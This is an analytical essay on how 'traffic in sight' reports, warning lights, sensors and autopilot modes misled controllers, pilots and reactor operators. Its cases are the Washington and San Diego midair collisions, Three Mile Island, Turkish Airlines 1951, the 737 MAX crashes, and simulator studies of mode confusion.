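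The instructor's last instruction, six seconds before the collision, is more informative. He asked the pilot to come left and added that he thought this was why the controller was asking. Moving left would have taken the helicopter further from the airplanes landing on runway 1, but it made little sense as a response to flight 5342, which was approaching from the left.

He had good reason to expect traffic for runway 1. In the previous year only 5–7% of airplanes landing to the north had used runway 33, and some pilots in his battalion had never met one on that helicopter route. People tend to look for what they expect and overlook signs of anything else, which psychologists call expectation bias. The line of lights to the south matched the usual pattern, so he had no reason to search elsewhere. In the last half-minute the airliner had moved outside his goggles' field of view as he looked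 ahead, and he would have had to turn his head to the left to find it.

The NTSB says the word "circling" would "possibly" have prompted that search, and its caution is reasonable. The crew did hear the runway number, and an airplane landing on runway 33 has to cross the helicopter route. But working that out required deliberate thought from a busy instructor who probably knew little about airplane approaches to that runway. Helicopters and airplanes also used separate radio frequencies, so the helicopter crew could hear the controller offer runway 33 but not the airliner's crew accept it.

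### Why the report was worth so little

An experienced Army instructor told investigators that he had sometimes requested visual separation from traffic he had not yet seen. For example, while flying south, he might hear about an airplane beyond the Wilson Bridge, too far away to be a danger. If he did not say he had it in sight, he might have to hold, and he expected to find it within 15 to 20 seconds anyway. He had never taught anyone to do this, but he assumed other pilots did it too.

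A pilot who says "traffic in sight" before finding the other airplane is mostly promising to deal with it. This usually does no harm, because the pilot normally finds the airplane in time. But a controller who takes the phrase literally will wrongly believe that the pilot has already seen it. The more often crews say "in sight" without having looked, the closer the phrase's likelihood ratio comes to 1, and the less a controller can infer from it about whether the crew sees the traffic.

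Nobody has measured how often Washington helicopter crews reported "traffic in sight" prematurely. The only direct evidence is one instructor's account of his own habits. The NTSB also considered the accident crew's quick reply and operators' descriptions of their routine, and concluded that practice had drifted away from the rules over many years. That conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether premature reports were common or occasional.

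In November 2024, two months before the accident, an FAA team checking the tower's work noted a few occasions on which a controller told arriving airplanes that a helicopter had them in sight and was maintaining visual separation. The helicopter's crew had not yet reported seeing anything, and the controller had not yet instructed them to keep clear. The controller seemed to be anticipating the usual answer. Some arriving crews were therefore told what a helicopter crew could see based only on what the controller expected.

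A former operations manager said the tower relied on pilots to provide visual separation "99% of the time", and almost every encounter ended safely. This record supported those expectations, but it was poor evidence of how accurate the reports were, because encounters usually end safely even when the report is mistaken.

The Board concluded that controllers could therefore overestimate how much a helicopter crew knew about traffic after an advisory, and underestimate how much more help it needed. In the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wilson (2026), who headed the investigation's air traffic control and human performance group, describes an incentive that made this worse. Controllers wanted to issue the advisory and approve visual separation as early as possible to reduce their workload. But the earlier they did this, the farther away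 the airplane was and the harder it was to identify, so the tower's routine encouraged crews to report traffic in sight when they were least likely to be right.

On the night of the accident, the controller could have doubted the first report, because it was dark, the airliner was more than six miles from the helicopter, and his radar showed several other arrivals in the same direction. But weighing all this takes time and attention, and accepting the report let him turn to someone else. In the final two minutes, he and the pilots on his frequencies made 29 transmissions, and he spent 60% of the time talking or listening.

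### When an alarm contradicts the report

The conflict alert gave the controller a reason to reconsider, but he had learned to give such alerts little weight. In the 30 minutes before the collision, the alert tone could be heard behind 18 of his transmissions. Some alerts lasted through several transmissions, and radar replays of the final 18 minutes show five separate activations. Controllers at the airport told investigators that alerts often sounded for aircraft on diverging paths, or kept sounding after controllers had dealt with the problem.

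Such alerts are common elsewhere too. The NTSB cites a 2007 study in which Allendoerfer and colleagues examined 607 conflict alerts at 22 air traffic facilities. Controllers at terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports, did not respond to 44% of them. When controllers at the facilities did act, they had done so before the alert began in 67% of cases. An estimated 81–87% of conflict alerts are nuisances, and the NTSB warned that this can desensitise controllers to the few that matter. The system at Washington also gave the same signal for mild and severe conflicts, so the controller had to work out how urgent each one was.

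Visual separation probably adds to the problem. It allows aircraft to pass closer than the standard distances, so an alert may sound while a crew is doing what it promised. A controller who has just heard "in sight" therefore has a ready explanation for the alarm.

About six seconds after the alert started, the Washington controller asked the crew for another report, which was unlikely to expose a mistake in the first one. His question was also hard to answer well because he gave the type of airplane but no direction, and the crew could not make out a CRJ at night. The crew said only "aircraft" in their reply, which might have been a sign of uncertainty, but pilots often shorten their replies.

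FAA rules called for a safety alert to both crews, with the position of the other aircraft and, if feasible, an instruction to turn, climb or descend. The NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25* (2026), another presentation to the Board, notes that an alert would have made both crews aware of how close they were. An instruction would also have removed the need to guess what the helicopter crew could see, since a pilot can follow it without having found the traffic. The controller asked a short question instead, which the Board attributed partly to workload, because a question takes less thought than an alert.

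An alert might still have failed, because the key press that blocked "pass behind that" could also have cut into a longer message, and little time remained. An FAA advisory circular estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to recognise an approaching aircraft as a threat and manoeuvre away from it. The question and its answer took about five of the last 20 seconds.

### What the airliner's crew may have inferred

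The crew of flight 5342 could hear the controller talking to the helicopter, PAT25, but not the helicopter's replies. If they were listening, they heard him ask whether PAT25 had the CRJ in sight, tell it to pass behind, and a few seconds later approve visual separation. From this half of the conversation, they could have concluded that the helicopter crew had seen them and would keep clear.

Such a conclusion would have been reasonable, but it would have depended on the controller's belief, which relied on the instructor's report, which was probably based on a different set of lights. The airliner's crew could also hear the instruction to pass behind, which the helicopter crew did not receive.

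The airliner's collision avoidance system announced "Traffic, traffic" about a second after the controller began his question. Under company guidance, pilots were to look for the traffic but not manoeuvre on that warning alone. The captain was then turning onto the final approach in a gusty wind, and the first officer was checking their speed and alignment. Reassuring words on the radio might have led them to search less.

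The NTSB could not establish whether this happened. The cockpit recorder captured no discussion of the helicopter, the controller's messages or the warning. The crew may have heard the exchange and felt reassured, or been too busy to take it in. Investigators asked three captains from the same airline how far they trusted the tower to keep helicopters away. One said he would look for the helicopter but assume that its crew would maintain visual separation. Another trusted the tower "one hundred percent". These answers show that some pilots readily make the inference, but not that this crew did.

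### San Diego, 1978

A collision in clear daylight 46 years earlier shows how a sighting report can mislead a controller even if it is true when the crew makes it. On 25 September 1978, Pacific Southwest Airlines Flight 182, a Boeing 727, struck a Cessna 172 while approaching San Diego. The collision killed 137 people in the two aircraft and seven on the ground. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report*, adopted in April 1979, reconstructs the exchanges from the cockpit recorder and the controllers' tapes.

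An approach controller told the airliner's crew about a Cessna three miles ahead. The first officer said "Got 'em", and the captain reported the traffic in sight. The controller instructed them to maintain visual separation and to contact the airport tower. He also told the Cessna pilot that the jet's crew had him in sight.

About 15 seconds after that instruction, the tower controller mentioned the Cessna again, now one mile ahead. The captain asked whether that was the one they were looking at, and the first officer answered, "Yeah, but I don't see him now." The captain told the tower they'd had it there a minute ago, and six seconds later added that he thought it had passed off to their right.

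The crew remained uncertain. When the first officer asked whether they were clear of the Cessna, the replies were "Supposed to be", "I guess" and "I hope". The crew did not report this uncertainty over the radio. A later visibility study found that the Cessna had been near the centre of both pilots' windshields until 90 seconds before the collision, and then just above the wipers.

The captain's two messages should have raised doubts, since the first was in the past tense. But the second reached the tower controller in an altered form. On the cockpit recorder, the captain says "I think" and apparently "passed". The air traffic transcript has "think he's passing". The controller did not remember the word "think" and testified that he had heard "he's passing off to our right". He therefore heard the captain's guess about an aircraft the crew could no longer see as a report that they were watching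 it.

The controller concluded that the crew "knew as much or more about the traffic than I did", so he gave them no further information. He had reason to think so, because his radar display did not show altitudes or label the aircraft, and he did not see the airliner by eye until after the collision.

As at Washington, a conflict alert sounded, this time at the approach control centre 19 seconds before the collision. The approach controller did not pass it on to the tower because he believed the airliner's crew had the Cessna in sight. At the moment of impact he was again telling the Cessna pilot that the jet had him in sight. He was relying on a report the crew had made almost a minute and a half earlier, and they had lost sight of the Cessna within about 20 seconds of making it.

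Between 1979 and 2026, the Board came to put more weight on the practice of relying on "traffic in sight" reports and less on the crew who gave a bad one. In 1979 it gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to maintain visual separation, including their failure to tell the controller that they no longer had the Cessna in sight. It listed the use of visual separation where radar separation was available as a contributing factor. In 2026 it included the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation in the probable cause, along with the placement of the helicopter route. It also found that the helicopter crew's failure to apply visual separation effectively was a cause.

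### Readback and hearback

To catch misheard radio messages, pilots repeat important instructions (readback) and controllers listen for mistakes (hearback). A hearback error occurs when the controller misses a mistake in the readback. The tower controller made a similar error with "I think he's passed", although the captain was giving information, not repeating an instruction.

In an FAA observational study at two air traffic control centres, cited by the NTSB, communication problems were the most frequent threat to safety. These were mostly congested frequencies, simultaneous transmissions, incorrect readbacks and pilots who did not respond. On average, 15% of threats led to a controller error, and 13% of errors led to a state with a reduced margin of safety. If errors that follow from threats are typical of all errors, about 2% of threats led to such a state. These figures cover threats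 and errors of every kind, so they don't measure how often pilots misread an instruction or how often controllers fail to notice.

A perfect readback at Washington could have revealed what the helicopter crew heard, but not what they saw. Earlier in the flight, the crew correctly read back an altimeter setting over the same poor radio, so the controller could be confident that they had received it. The traffic advisory required them only to say that the traffic was in sight, so their reply contained none of its details. If the instructor had repeated the airplane's route, the controller might have noticed that "circling" was missing, but he still could not have checked which light the instructor was looking at.

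### The case for visual separation

Controllers and helicopter operators had practical reasons for relying on visual separation. The tower's operations manager called it "paramount" to handling the volume of traffic at Washington. The helicopter routes ran close to the runway approaches, so always applying the standard distances would have meant often holding helicopters and sometimes sending airliners around for another approach. Both add radio calls and congestion, which bring their own risks. The former operations manager thought most controllers were uncomfortable separating the aircraft by eye themselves, because a helicopter's exact position is hard to judge from the tower, especially at night.

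Coast Guard pilots also considered visual separation useful. Night vision goggles let crews see aircraft lights from far away, and with two pilots, one can look for traffic while the other flies. Experiments also support giving crews advisories. In field trials that the NTSB cites from an Australian review, traffic alerts made pilots' searches for other aircraft eight times as effective.

A voluntary reporting system held only 33 reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport from 1988 to 2024, or about 0.9 a year. That count leaves out every mistake that nobody noticed.

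The Board answered that the limits of human vision are part of the procedure and that telling pilots to be more careful will not remove them. Cockpit structures and goggles restrict the view, and city lights can hide an aircraft. An aircraft on a collision course also barely moves across the windshield, so it attracts little attention. In one model based on flight tests, with aircraft closing at 120 knots in daylight, the chance that a pilot would spot the other aircraft did not reach 85% until 12 seconds before the collision. A pilot needs 12.5 seconds to get out of the way.

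That model draws on pilots who had received no warning, so it applies better to the airliner's crew than to the helicopter's, which had received an advisory. But advisories help mainly by telling pilots where to look, and this one left the instructor searching in the wrong place. The Board concluded that using pilots' visual separation as a primary way to keep helicopters and airplanes apart created unacceptable risk in Washington's airspace. It recommended recurrent scenario-based training for all controllers on when to use visual separation and on its limits, but did not ask the FAA to abolish the procedure nationwide.

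The FAA's first changes reduced how often anyone at Washington would have to depend on a "traffic in sight" report. It restricted the airspace immediately after the accident. In February 2025 it cut the planned good-weather arrival rate on runway 1 from 36 airplanes an hour to 30. In March it removed the stretch of helicopter route between Hains Point and the Wilson Bridge, and barred the use of runway 33 and some other runways during specific helicopter operations nearby. A system that spaces arrivals by time came into partial use in October 2025. The approach controllers had had it for at least ten years without activating it.

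Some of the FAA's work extended beyond Washington. In July 2025 it withdrew a plan to cancel its standard for radio equipment that prevents simultaneous transmissions from blocking each other, and asked for comments on newer technology. In January 2026 it said it aimed to update helicopter charts in major metropolitan areas by 29 October and would tighten the rules in December for designing helicopter routes.

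## Indicators that show something other than what the reader assumes

Every indicator takes its input from one point in a system, and the person looking at it often wants to know about a different point. People can therefore read too much into a warning light, even though it responds to its input the same way every time and so isn't affected by the habits that made "traffic in sight" hard to interpret at Washington.

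When a control system signals a valve to close to stop a flow, a light connected to that signal shows only that the system sent the order. The operator wants to know whether the flow has stopped. As long as the valve works, the flow stops whenever the system sends the order, so the light is a reliable sign of both. Operators can therefore see years of correct readings without learning that the light doesn't measure the flow, and they may find out only when the valve fails.

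Duplicate sensors can also mislead a crew, which may look at one sensor's reading while the automation acts on the other's. A crew may also lack a warning that the designers intended it to have, because the warning does not work or was never installed. Investigators have traced accidents to each of these faults.

### Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979, when a pump that supplied water to the steam system failed. With nothing carrying heat away, pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose until a relief valve opened (Marsh, 2023, *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*). When the pressure fell, the control system signalled the valve to close, but it stuck open.

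During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the operators relied on a red light to tell whether a relief valve was open. The light was on only while an electrical signal was being sent to open the valve. When it went off about 13 seconds into the accident, the operators concluded that the valve had closed, but it was still open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before anyone shut the block valve, which could have stopped the leak. In a draft analysis of the operators' mistakes, the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's special inquiry noted that the light's label implied that it showed the valve's actual position (Cornell, 1979).

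The original control room had no light for this valve. The plant added one after the valve stuck open in March 1978, but the new light could not show that the valve was stuck. The President's Commission on the accident found that the light contributed to the confusion a year later.

Suppose, for illustration, that the valve sticks open on 1 in 50 of the occasions when it should close. The light goes off when the signal ends, whether or not the valve sticks, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and an operator who sees it go off should still put the chance of an open valve at 1 in 50. If the light were instead controlled by a switch on the valve itself and were correct 99% of the time, seeing it go off would lower the odds of a stuck valve from 1:49 to about 1:4,850. The inquiry staff thought that such a direct indicator would have led the operators to close the block valve well before any core damage.

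The operators' emergency procedure listed two other symptoms of an open relief valve: high temperature and pressure in the tank that collected its discharge, and a discharge pipe hotter than 200°F. Both symptoms were present, but they were hard to interpret because a neighbouring safety valve, or possibly the relief valve itself, had been leaking since the autumn of 1978. Because of the leak, the operators were used to a warm pipe and had to pump out the tank about once a shift.

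The tank's gauges were behind the main control panel, a walk of about 50 feet, and showed only current values. Between 10 and 15 minutes into the accident, an operator found the tank full. Shortly afterwards a safety disc on the tank burst, and a supervisor from the plant's other reactor found the tank empty. The crew worked out that the disc had burst, but they thought that the old leak had nearly filled the tank and that the relief valve had opened briefly and added the last of the water. A recording of the level over time could have shown them that water was still arriving.

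The pipe temperature misled the operators more. They apparently believed that a stuck-open valve would heat the pipe to over 500°F, but the pipe could only reach about 300°F. During the accident they saw readings as high as 285°F. Because they expected a much higher temperature, this strong evidence of an open valve looked to them like evidence that it was closed.

Almost two hours into the accident, a supervisor arriving for the next shift noticed that the relief valve's pipe was at 229°F, about 25 degrees hotter than the safety valve's. If the old leak had been coming from the safety valve, that valve's pipe should have been at least as hot. The supervisor correctly concluded that the relief valve was open, and the crew closed the block valve. The operators had already dismissed a higher reading, but the supervisor was able to interpret this one by comparing it with the temperature of the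 adjacent pipe.

A second indicator led to an even more damaging mistake. The reactor had no gauge that measured its water level directly. Operators used the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that controls the cooling circuit's pressure, to judge how much water the circuit held. This normally works, but when water escapes through a valve at the top of the pressuriser, steam can form elsewhere in the circuit and force water up into the tank. The pressuriser's level then rises while the reactor loses water.

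The operators were strongly warned in training against letting the pressuriser fill completely. Their procedure for a loss of coolant listed falling pressure together with a falling pressuriser level as the signs to look for, but they saw the pressure fall and the level rise. About two minutes into the accident, they cut back the emergency cooling water, which had started automatically. For most of the next hour and a half, the net flow was about 25 gallons a minute instead of 1,000. The core would have escaped serious damage if they had left the water running, even with the relief valve open.

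The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had made the same assumption about the level. After an incident at a Californian plant in 1978, it told most of its customers that pressuriser level and coolant pressure "assure that the Reactor Coolant System is filled", according to part of the inquiry's draft report on earlier warnings (Denton, 1980). The level gauge at Three Mile Island was working properly, but operators and engineers had misunderstood what its reading implied about the reactor.

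### Flight 1951: two altimeters, two heights

Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009. It had two radio altimeters, which use radio waves to measure height above the ground. The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, took its height from the left altimeter, while the autopilot was using the right one.

The Dutch Safety Board (2010) established that the left altimeter showed −8 feet when the aircraft was at about 2,000 feet and beginning its final descent. At about 1,950 feet, the autothrottle reduced the engines to idle, as it normally would just before touchdown. The autopilot continued to follow the glideslope, a radio beam that marks the correct descent path. With the engines at idle, the autopilot could stay on the beam only by raising the nose further and further, and the aircraft slowed.

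The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated just below 500 feet. The crew then applied thrust, but the aircraft was too low to recover. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Preliminary Report* (2009), it crashed at 10:26 local time, 1.5 kilometres from the runway. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

An airliner on approach typically descends at 700 to 1,000 feet a minute, so the crew would have had about one and a half to two minutes to notice the problem as the aircraft descended from 1,950 to 500 feet. During the descent, the aircraft's systems used two incompatible values for its height. The autothrottle was operating as if the wheels were about to touch the runway, while the autopilot was still flying an approach. An overseer who asked what height the aircraft "believed" it was at would have needed to specify which system they meant.

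In a warning a week after the crash, the Dutch Safety Board (2009) described the altimeter's malfunction as visible. But a pilot who noticed −8 feet on the left display without knowing that the autothrottle used that altimeter could mistake the reading for a minor fault, since aircraft also have altimeters that work from air pressure.

The low thrust may also have looked normal. Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway, and an aircraft that has to lose extra height needs little thrust. A pilot who saw the engines go to idle at 1,950 feet could therefore have attributed it to the descent. That explanation became less plausible as the speed dropped and the nose rose, which were the signs the crew most needed to act on. Their late response suggests that they thought the automation was still controlling the speed.

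The same altimeter had malfunctioned twice before, according to AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say*. In *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951*, the pilot James Albright writes that the autothrottle had also cut thrust on two of this aircraft's earlier flights, and that radio altimeters were the airline's most frequently reported 737-800 maintenance problem. The aircraft had survived those faults, so they could have served as a warning, but they could also have taught people to treat a bad altimeter reading as a nuisance.

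### The 737 MAX: a missing alert

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wings stall. The Boeing 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose. The left one was misaligned on Lion Air Flight 610, which took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Bellamy (2019) summarises the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, which made 89 findings about the causes.

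In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues reconstruct what the pilots saw. The 737's left-side electronics feed the captain's displays, and separate right-side electronics feed the first officer's. If the two sides disagree, the pilots have to work out which is right. As the nose lifted for take-off, the captain's stick shaker began to warn of a stall and continued throughout the flight. Seconds after it started, alerts appeared for disagreements in altitude and airspeed and for a difference in control pressure.

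All these warnings came from the one bad sensor, but none indicated that it was the cause. The AOA DISAGREE alert would have shown the pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings, but it did not appear because Boeing had failed to enable it correctly while developing the MAX. This fault affected many of the aircraft.

The left sensor also fed a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which Boeing had designed to make the MAX handle like the previous model. MCAS worked only with the flaps up, so the crew unknowingly enabled it when they retracted the flaps after take-off. Because the sensor's reading was wrong, MCAS began to force the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

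Nobody had told this crew that MCAS existed. The nose kept dropping, and the aircraft's response to the captain's control inputs did not clearly indicate the cause. Pulling back on the control column stops the autopilot from pushing the nose down, but Boeing had disabled that cut-off for MCAS, so pulling back did not stop MCAS. To a pilot who didn't know which system was active, the column would seem to work sometimes and fail at other times. Barshi and colleagues treat this as a form of mode confusion, a wider problem with cockpit automation.

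The captain may have concluded that the stall warning was false, but this is uncertain. He agreed to retract the flaps, which would have been dangerous if the aircraft really was about to stall. The aircraft was climbing and only his own stick shaker was active, which was good evidence that the warning was false. He also called for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which could have identified the working airspeed display. The first officer had trouble finding it, and there is no evidence that the crew completed it.

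The captain had not identified the fault, but for a while he used a thumb switch to return the stabiliser to a safe position after each MCAS activation. He never said what he was doing. At one point the crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS from reactivating. The flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out, but someone retracted them. After 21 activations the captain handed control to the first officer, who may not have known how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer corrected too little, and the aircraft dived. The recording ended 11 minutes and 38 seconds after take-off, according to times that AirInsight (2019) gives from the final report.

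Boeing maintained that the missing alert was not essential for flying the aircraft, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. That position has some merit for the final flight, because the pilots already knew that their instruments disagreed and the alert would not have mentioned MCAS. The alert might even have delayed their response to the airspeed problem if they had dealt with its checklist first.

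The alert mattered more on the aircraft's previous flight, which had the same bad sensor and landed safely. Without the alert, that crew could not report that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The Indonesian investigators found that its absence made it harder for the maintenance engineer to fix the problem. The engineer had to infer the state of the sensors from the crew's report, which could include only what the cockpit had shown them. The faulty sensor was still on the aircraft when the next crew took off.

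### Would a well-trained crew have cross-checked?

One response to these accidents is that a competent crew compares instruments instead of relying on a single light or sensor. Other reactor crews did identify a stuck relief valve and shut it off much sooner, in two to three minutes at Beznau in Switzerland in 1974 and in about 20 minutes at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 1977. But nobody recorded how the Beznau operators recognised the fault. Their reactor also came from a different manufacturer, and they may have had better indicators.

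The operators at Three Mile Island did cross-check, but the old leak seemed to explain what they found, and their emergency procedures did not specify how hot a stuck-open valve could make the pipe. Comparing more instruments would have helped only if the operators had known what each reading should have been.

The inquiry staff accepted that the operators could in theory have recognised the open valve from the information they had. Even so, they declined to attribute the accident to "operator error", the cause given in an earlier government report. They thought the larger problem was the whole system of training, operation, control room design and maintenance. This seems fair, particularly since the manufacturer had also misunderstood the pressuriser level.

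The case for blaming the crew is stronger on Flight 1951. The pilots could have seen that the aircraft was flying too slowly without knowing anything about the autothrottle's wiring. *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) reports that three qualified pilots were in the cockpit: a captain acting as instructor, a first officer gaining experience of the route, and a safety pilot observing them. Albright complains that the investigators blamed Boeing and treated the crew like bystanders, but adds that the crew were in fact bystanders.

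The Dutch Safety Board criticized the pilots more in its final report than that complaint suggests. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary, the Board attributed the accident to "a convergence of circumstances", including the altimeter fault, the way air traffic control handled the approach, and the crew's failure to follow standard procedures, chiefly their neglect of signs that they should abandon the approach.

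Knowing about the wiring could still have warned the crew earlier. Boeing's manuals advised against using the autopilot and autothrottle with a faulty radio altimeter during approach and landing, and after the crash the Board urged the company to draw more attention to this advice. A crew who followed it would have been controlling the thrust themselves, whether or not they knew which altimeter the autothrottle used. Boeing already knew that a bad altimeter could cause the autothrottle to cut thrust in flight but, according to Albright, had reasoned that the cockpit had more than enough warnings to alert the pilots.

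Boeing's designers let MCAS on the MAX rely on a single sensor, partly because of assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction. Indonesian investigators found that these assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong, according to World of Aviation. In practice, the safeguard against sensor failure was the pilots' ability to cross-check, yet neither the flight manual nor crew training mentioned MCAS. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* reports that the head of the investigation called MCAS's design and certification inadequate.

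Lion Air's pilots could have handled some parts of the emergency better, and completing the airspeed checklist might have given them a reliable speed. But comparing the left and right displays would not have revealed a function they had never heard of. Barshi and colleagues point out that a continuous stall warning just after take-off causes fear, which reduces the working memory needed to reason through a complex problem. In that state, even a capable crew may be unable to do a cross-check that looks simple in an office.

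Telling pilots about MCAS did not solve the problem either. On 10 March 2019, just over four months after the Lion Air crash, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing all 157 people on board. Its crew supposedly knew about MCAS and had recently reviewed the procedure for disabling it.

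## Autopilot modes and what pilots believe the automation is doing

The Lion Air crew could not have known what MCAS would do, because nobody had told them it existed. Airline pilots do learn the names of their autopilot's ordinary modes, the states that determine which inputs the automation uses and how it responds to them, but they can still be wrong about which mode is active or what it will do next. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, quote Earl Wiener's list of the questions pilots most often asked in computerised cockpits: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

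### What a mode determines

A crew can make an airliner descend in several ways. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold a rate of descent the pilot has set, and engine thrust controls the airspeed. In open descent, a mode on some Airbus aircraft, the engines go to idle and the autopilot uses the nose to control the airspeed, so the aircraft descends as steeply as it must to keep its speed. The two descents may look alike for a while, but if the aircraft starts to slow down, the automation adds thrust in vertical speed mode and lowers the nose in open descent.

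To predict what the automation will do in a given mode, a pilot needs to know what it is controlling, which data it is using, which targets it is pursuing, and what it will do when it reaches or misses them. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe propose basing training on these four items. The crew of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 would have needed to know which data the automation was using to see why a faulty left altimeter mattered.

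Pilots select the simpler modes on a panel where they also dial in a target speed, heading or altitude. They can instead type a whole route into the flight management computer and have the automation follow it. Vertical navigation (VNAV) mode handles the vertical part of the route. Its submodes follow a calculated path, hold a speed or hold an altitude.

The flight mode annunciator, a strip at the top of each pilot's main display, shows the active modes in short codes, along with any armed modes, which take over when some condition is met. It is a partial report because it shows only the mode's name, and the pilot has to remember how that mode behaves. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots should be able to say at any time what they told the aircraft to do, whether it is doing that, and what they planned for it to do next.

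Modes also change without any pilot action. Some changes happen when the aircraft meets a condition, such as reaching its target altitude. Others keep the aircraft within safe limits. On the Boeing 737-300, for example, a pilot may set a rate of climb so steep that the aircraft loses too much speed. The automation then switches from vertical speed mode to level change mode, and the rate of climb can change sharply.

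*Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and Andrade, 2022) describes how wind can have a similar effect on VNAV. An unexpected tailwind can push a descending aircraft above its calculated path. If the automation cannot keep the aircraft within 150 feet of the path without gaining more speed, it switches to the speed submode and stops following the path. The aircraft may then cross a point on its route too high, and the only sign on the mode strip is that one VNAV label has replaced another.

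A pilot's own input can also select a mode the pilot did not intend. Sarter and Woods describe how this contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. On that aircraft, choosing a lower target altitude normally did not change the mode. But within 200 feet of its previous target, the aircraft was already in a mode for levelling off, and choosing a lower altitude then activated open descent. The engines went to idle, and the crew discovered what had happened only 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover.

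Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise how close the aircraft was to the old target, so expected no mode change and may not have checked for one. If that is right, the pilot was wrong about the mode because of an earlier mistake about altitude.

### What pilots knew about their own autopilots

Sarter and Woods first asked 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe occasions when the automation had surprised them. Of 887 pilots, 135 (15%) replied, so those who had had trouble may be over-represented. About two-thirds of respondents agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand.

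Twenty-eight of the pilots' reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded, and 38 concerned the logic of vertical navigation (VNAV). In one report, controllers had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not updated the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have started, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before they worked out why. The automation then flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path.

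To find out how common such gaps were, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots each fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in airline service, and six were about to finish training on it. The experimenters built the trip around situations that the survey and their observations of training had shown to be difficult, and questioned the pilots during quiet periods.

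Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse on questions about how the automation would behave.

| What the pilot had to know | Pilots who knew it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| To disconnect the autothrottle when abandoning a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| Both mode labels that matter during the take-off roll | 5 |
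| The height at which go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| All three ways of leaving approach mode | 3 |
| How the automation controls speed in a VNAV path descent | 9 |
| How it controls speed in a VNAV speed descent | 8 |

The abandoned take-off is the most worrying item. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the engines towards take-off thrust. If a pilot pulls the levers back at 40 knots without disconnecting the autothrottle, it will push them forward again. Sixteen pilots did not mention disconnecting it when they described what they would do, although three realised the omission when asked directly. One of the four who included this step thought it was simply standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

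Some pilots also did not know how to get out of approach mode. They have to do this at once when a controller tells them to turn away from other traffic, which sometimes happens at short notice. Seven pilots knew no way to do it, and another seven suggested at least one method that worked and at least one that did not.

Sarter and Woods chose the situations for their difficulty, so these figures do not show how often pilots get into trouble in ordinary flying. Describing a procedure also differs from carrying it out, and some pilots said they would have held the levers back by hand. But the results show that a pilot can operate an autopilot competently for a long time without being able to predict what it will do. The experienced pilots averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

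Sarter and Woods explain why gaps in pilots' understanding persist. Pilots stick to a few methods they know well and seldom meet situations that would expose their misunderstandings. When they do, the displays may give too little feedback for pilots to learn from them. If pilots are asked in a survey whether they understand their automation, their answers will therefore miss some of what they don't understand.

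### Where pilots looked

A pilot who misses a mode change may not have looked at the label, or may have looked without understanding it. To distinguish these cases, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded pilots' eye movements in a study published in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a presentation Mumaw gave while at Boeing, describes the design. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Controllers' instructions repeatedly took them out of the modes they had planned to use. The experimenters put a false label on the mode display twice for pitch and once for the autothrottle. After the flight, the pilots took a test of how they thought the automation worked.

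The pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than the mode labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed modes. Albano and colleagues cite an earlier study, also by Mumaw and others, in which crews usually spent less than 5% of their viewing time on the mode display.

That percentage is weak evidence of neglect, even though it sounds low. Five per cent of an hour is three minutes, which is enough time to read a few short codes if the pilot looks when they change. An average over a whole flight does not show when the pilot looked.

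In one of the planted problems, the experimenters set VNAV to its altitude-holding submode during cruise, so the aircraft would not begin its descent at the planned point. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only 4 of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right submode in time. Of the other 16, 9 looked directly at the label showing the wrong submode and did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised.

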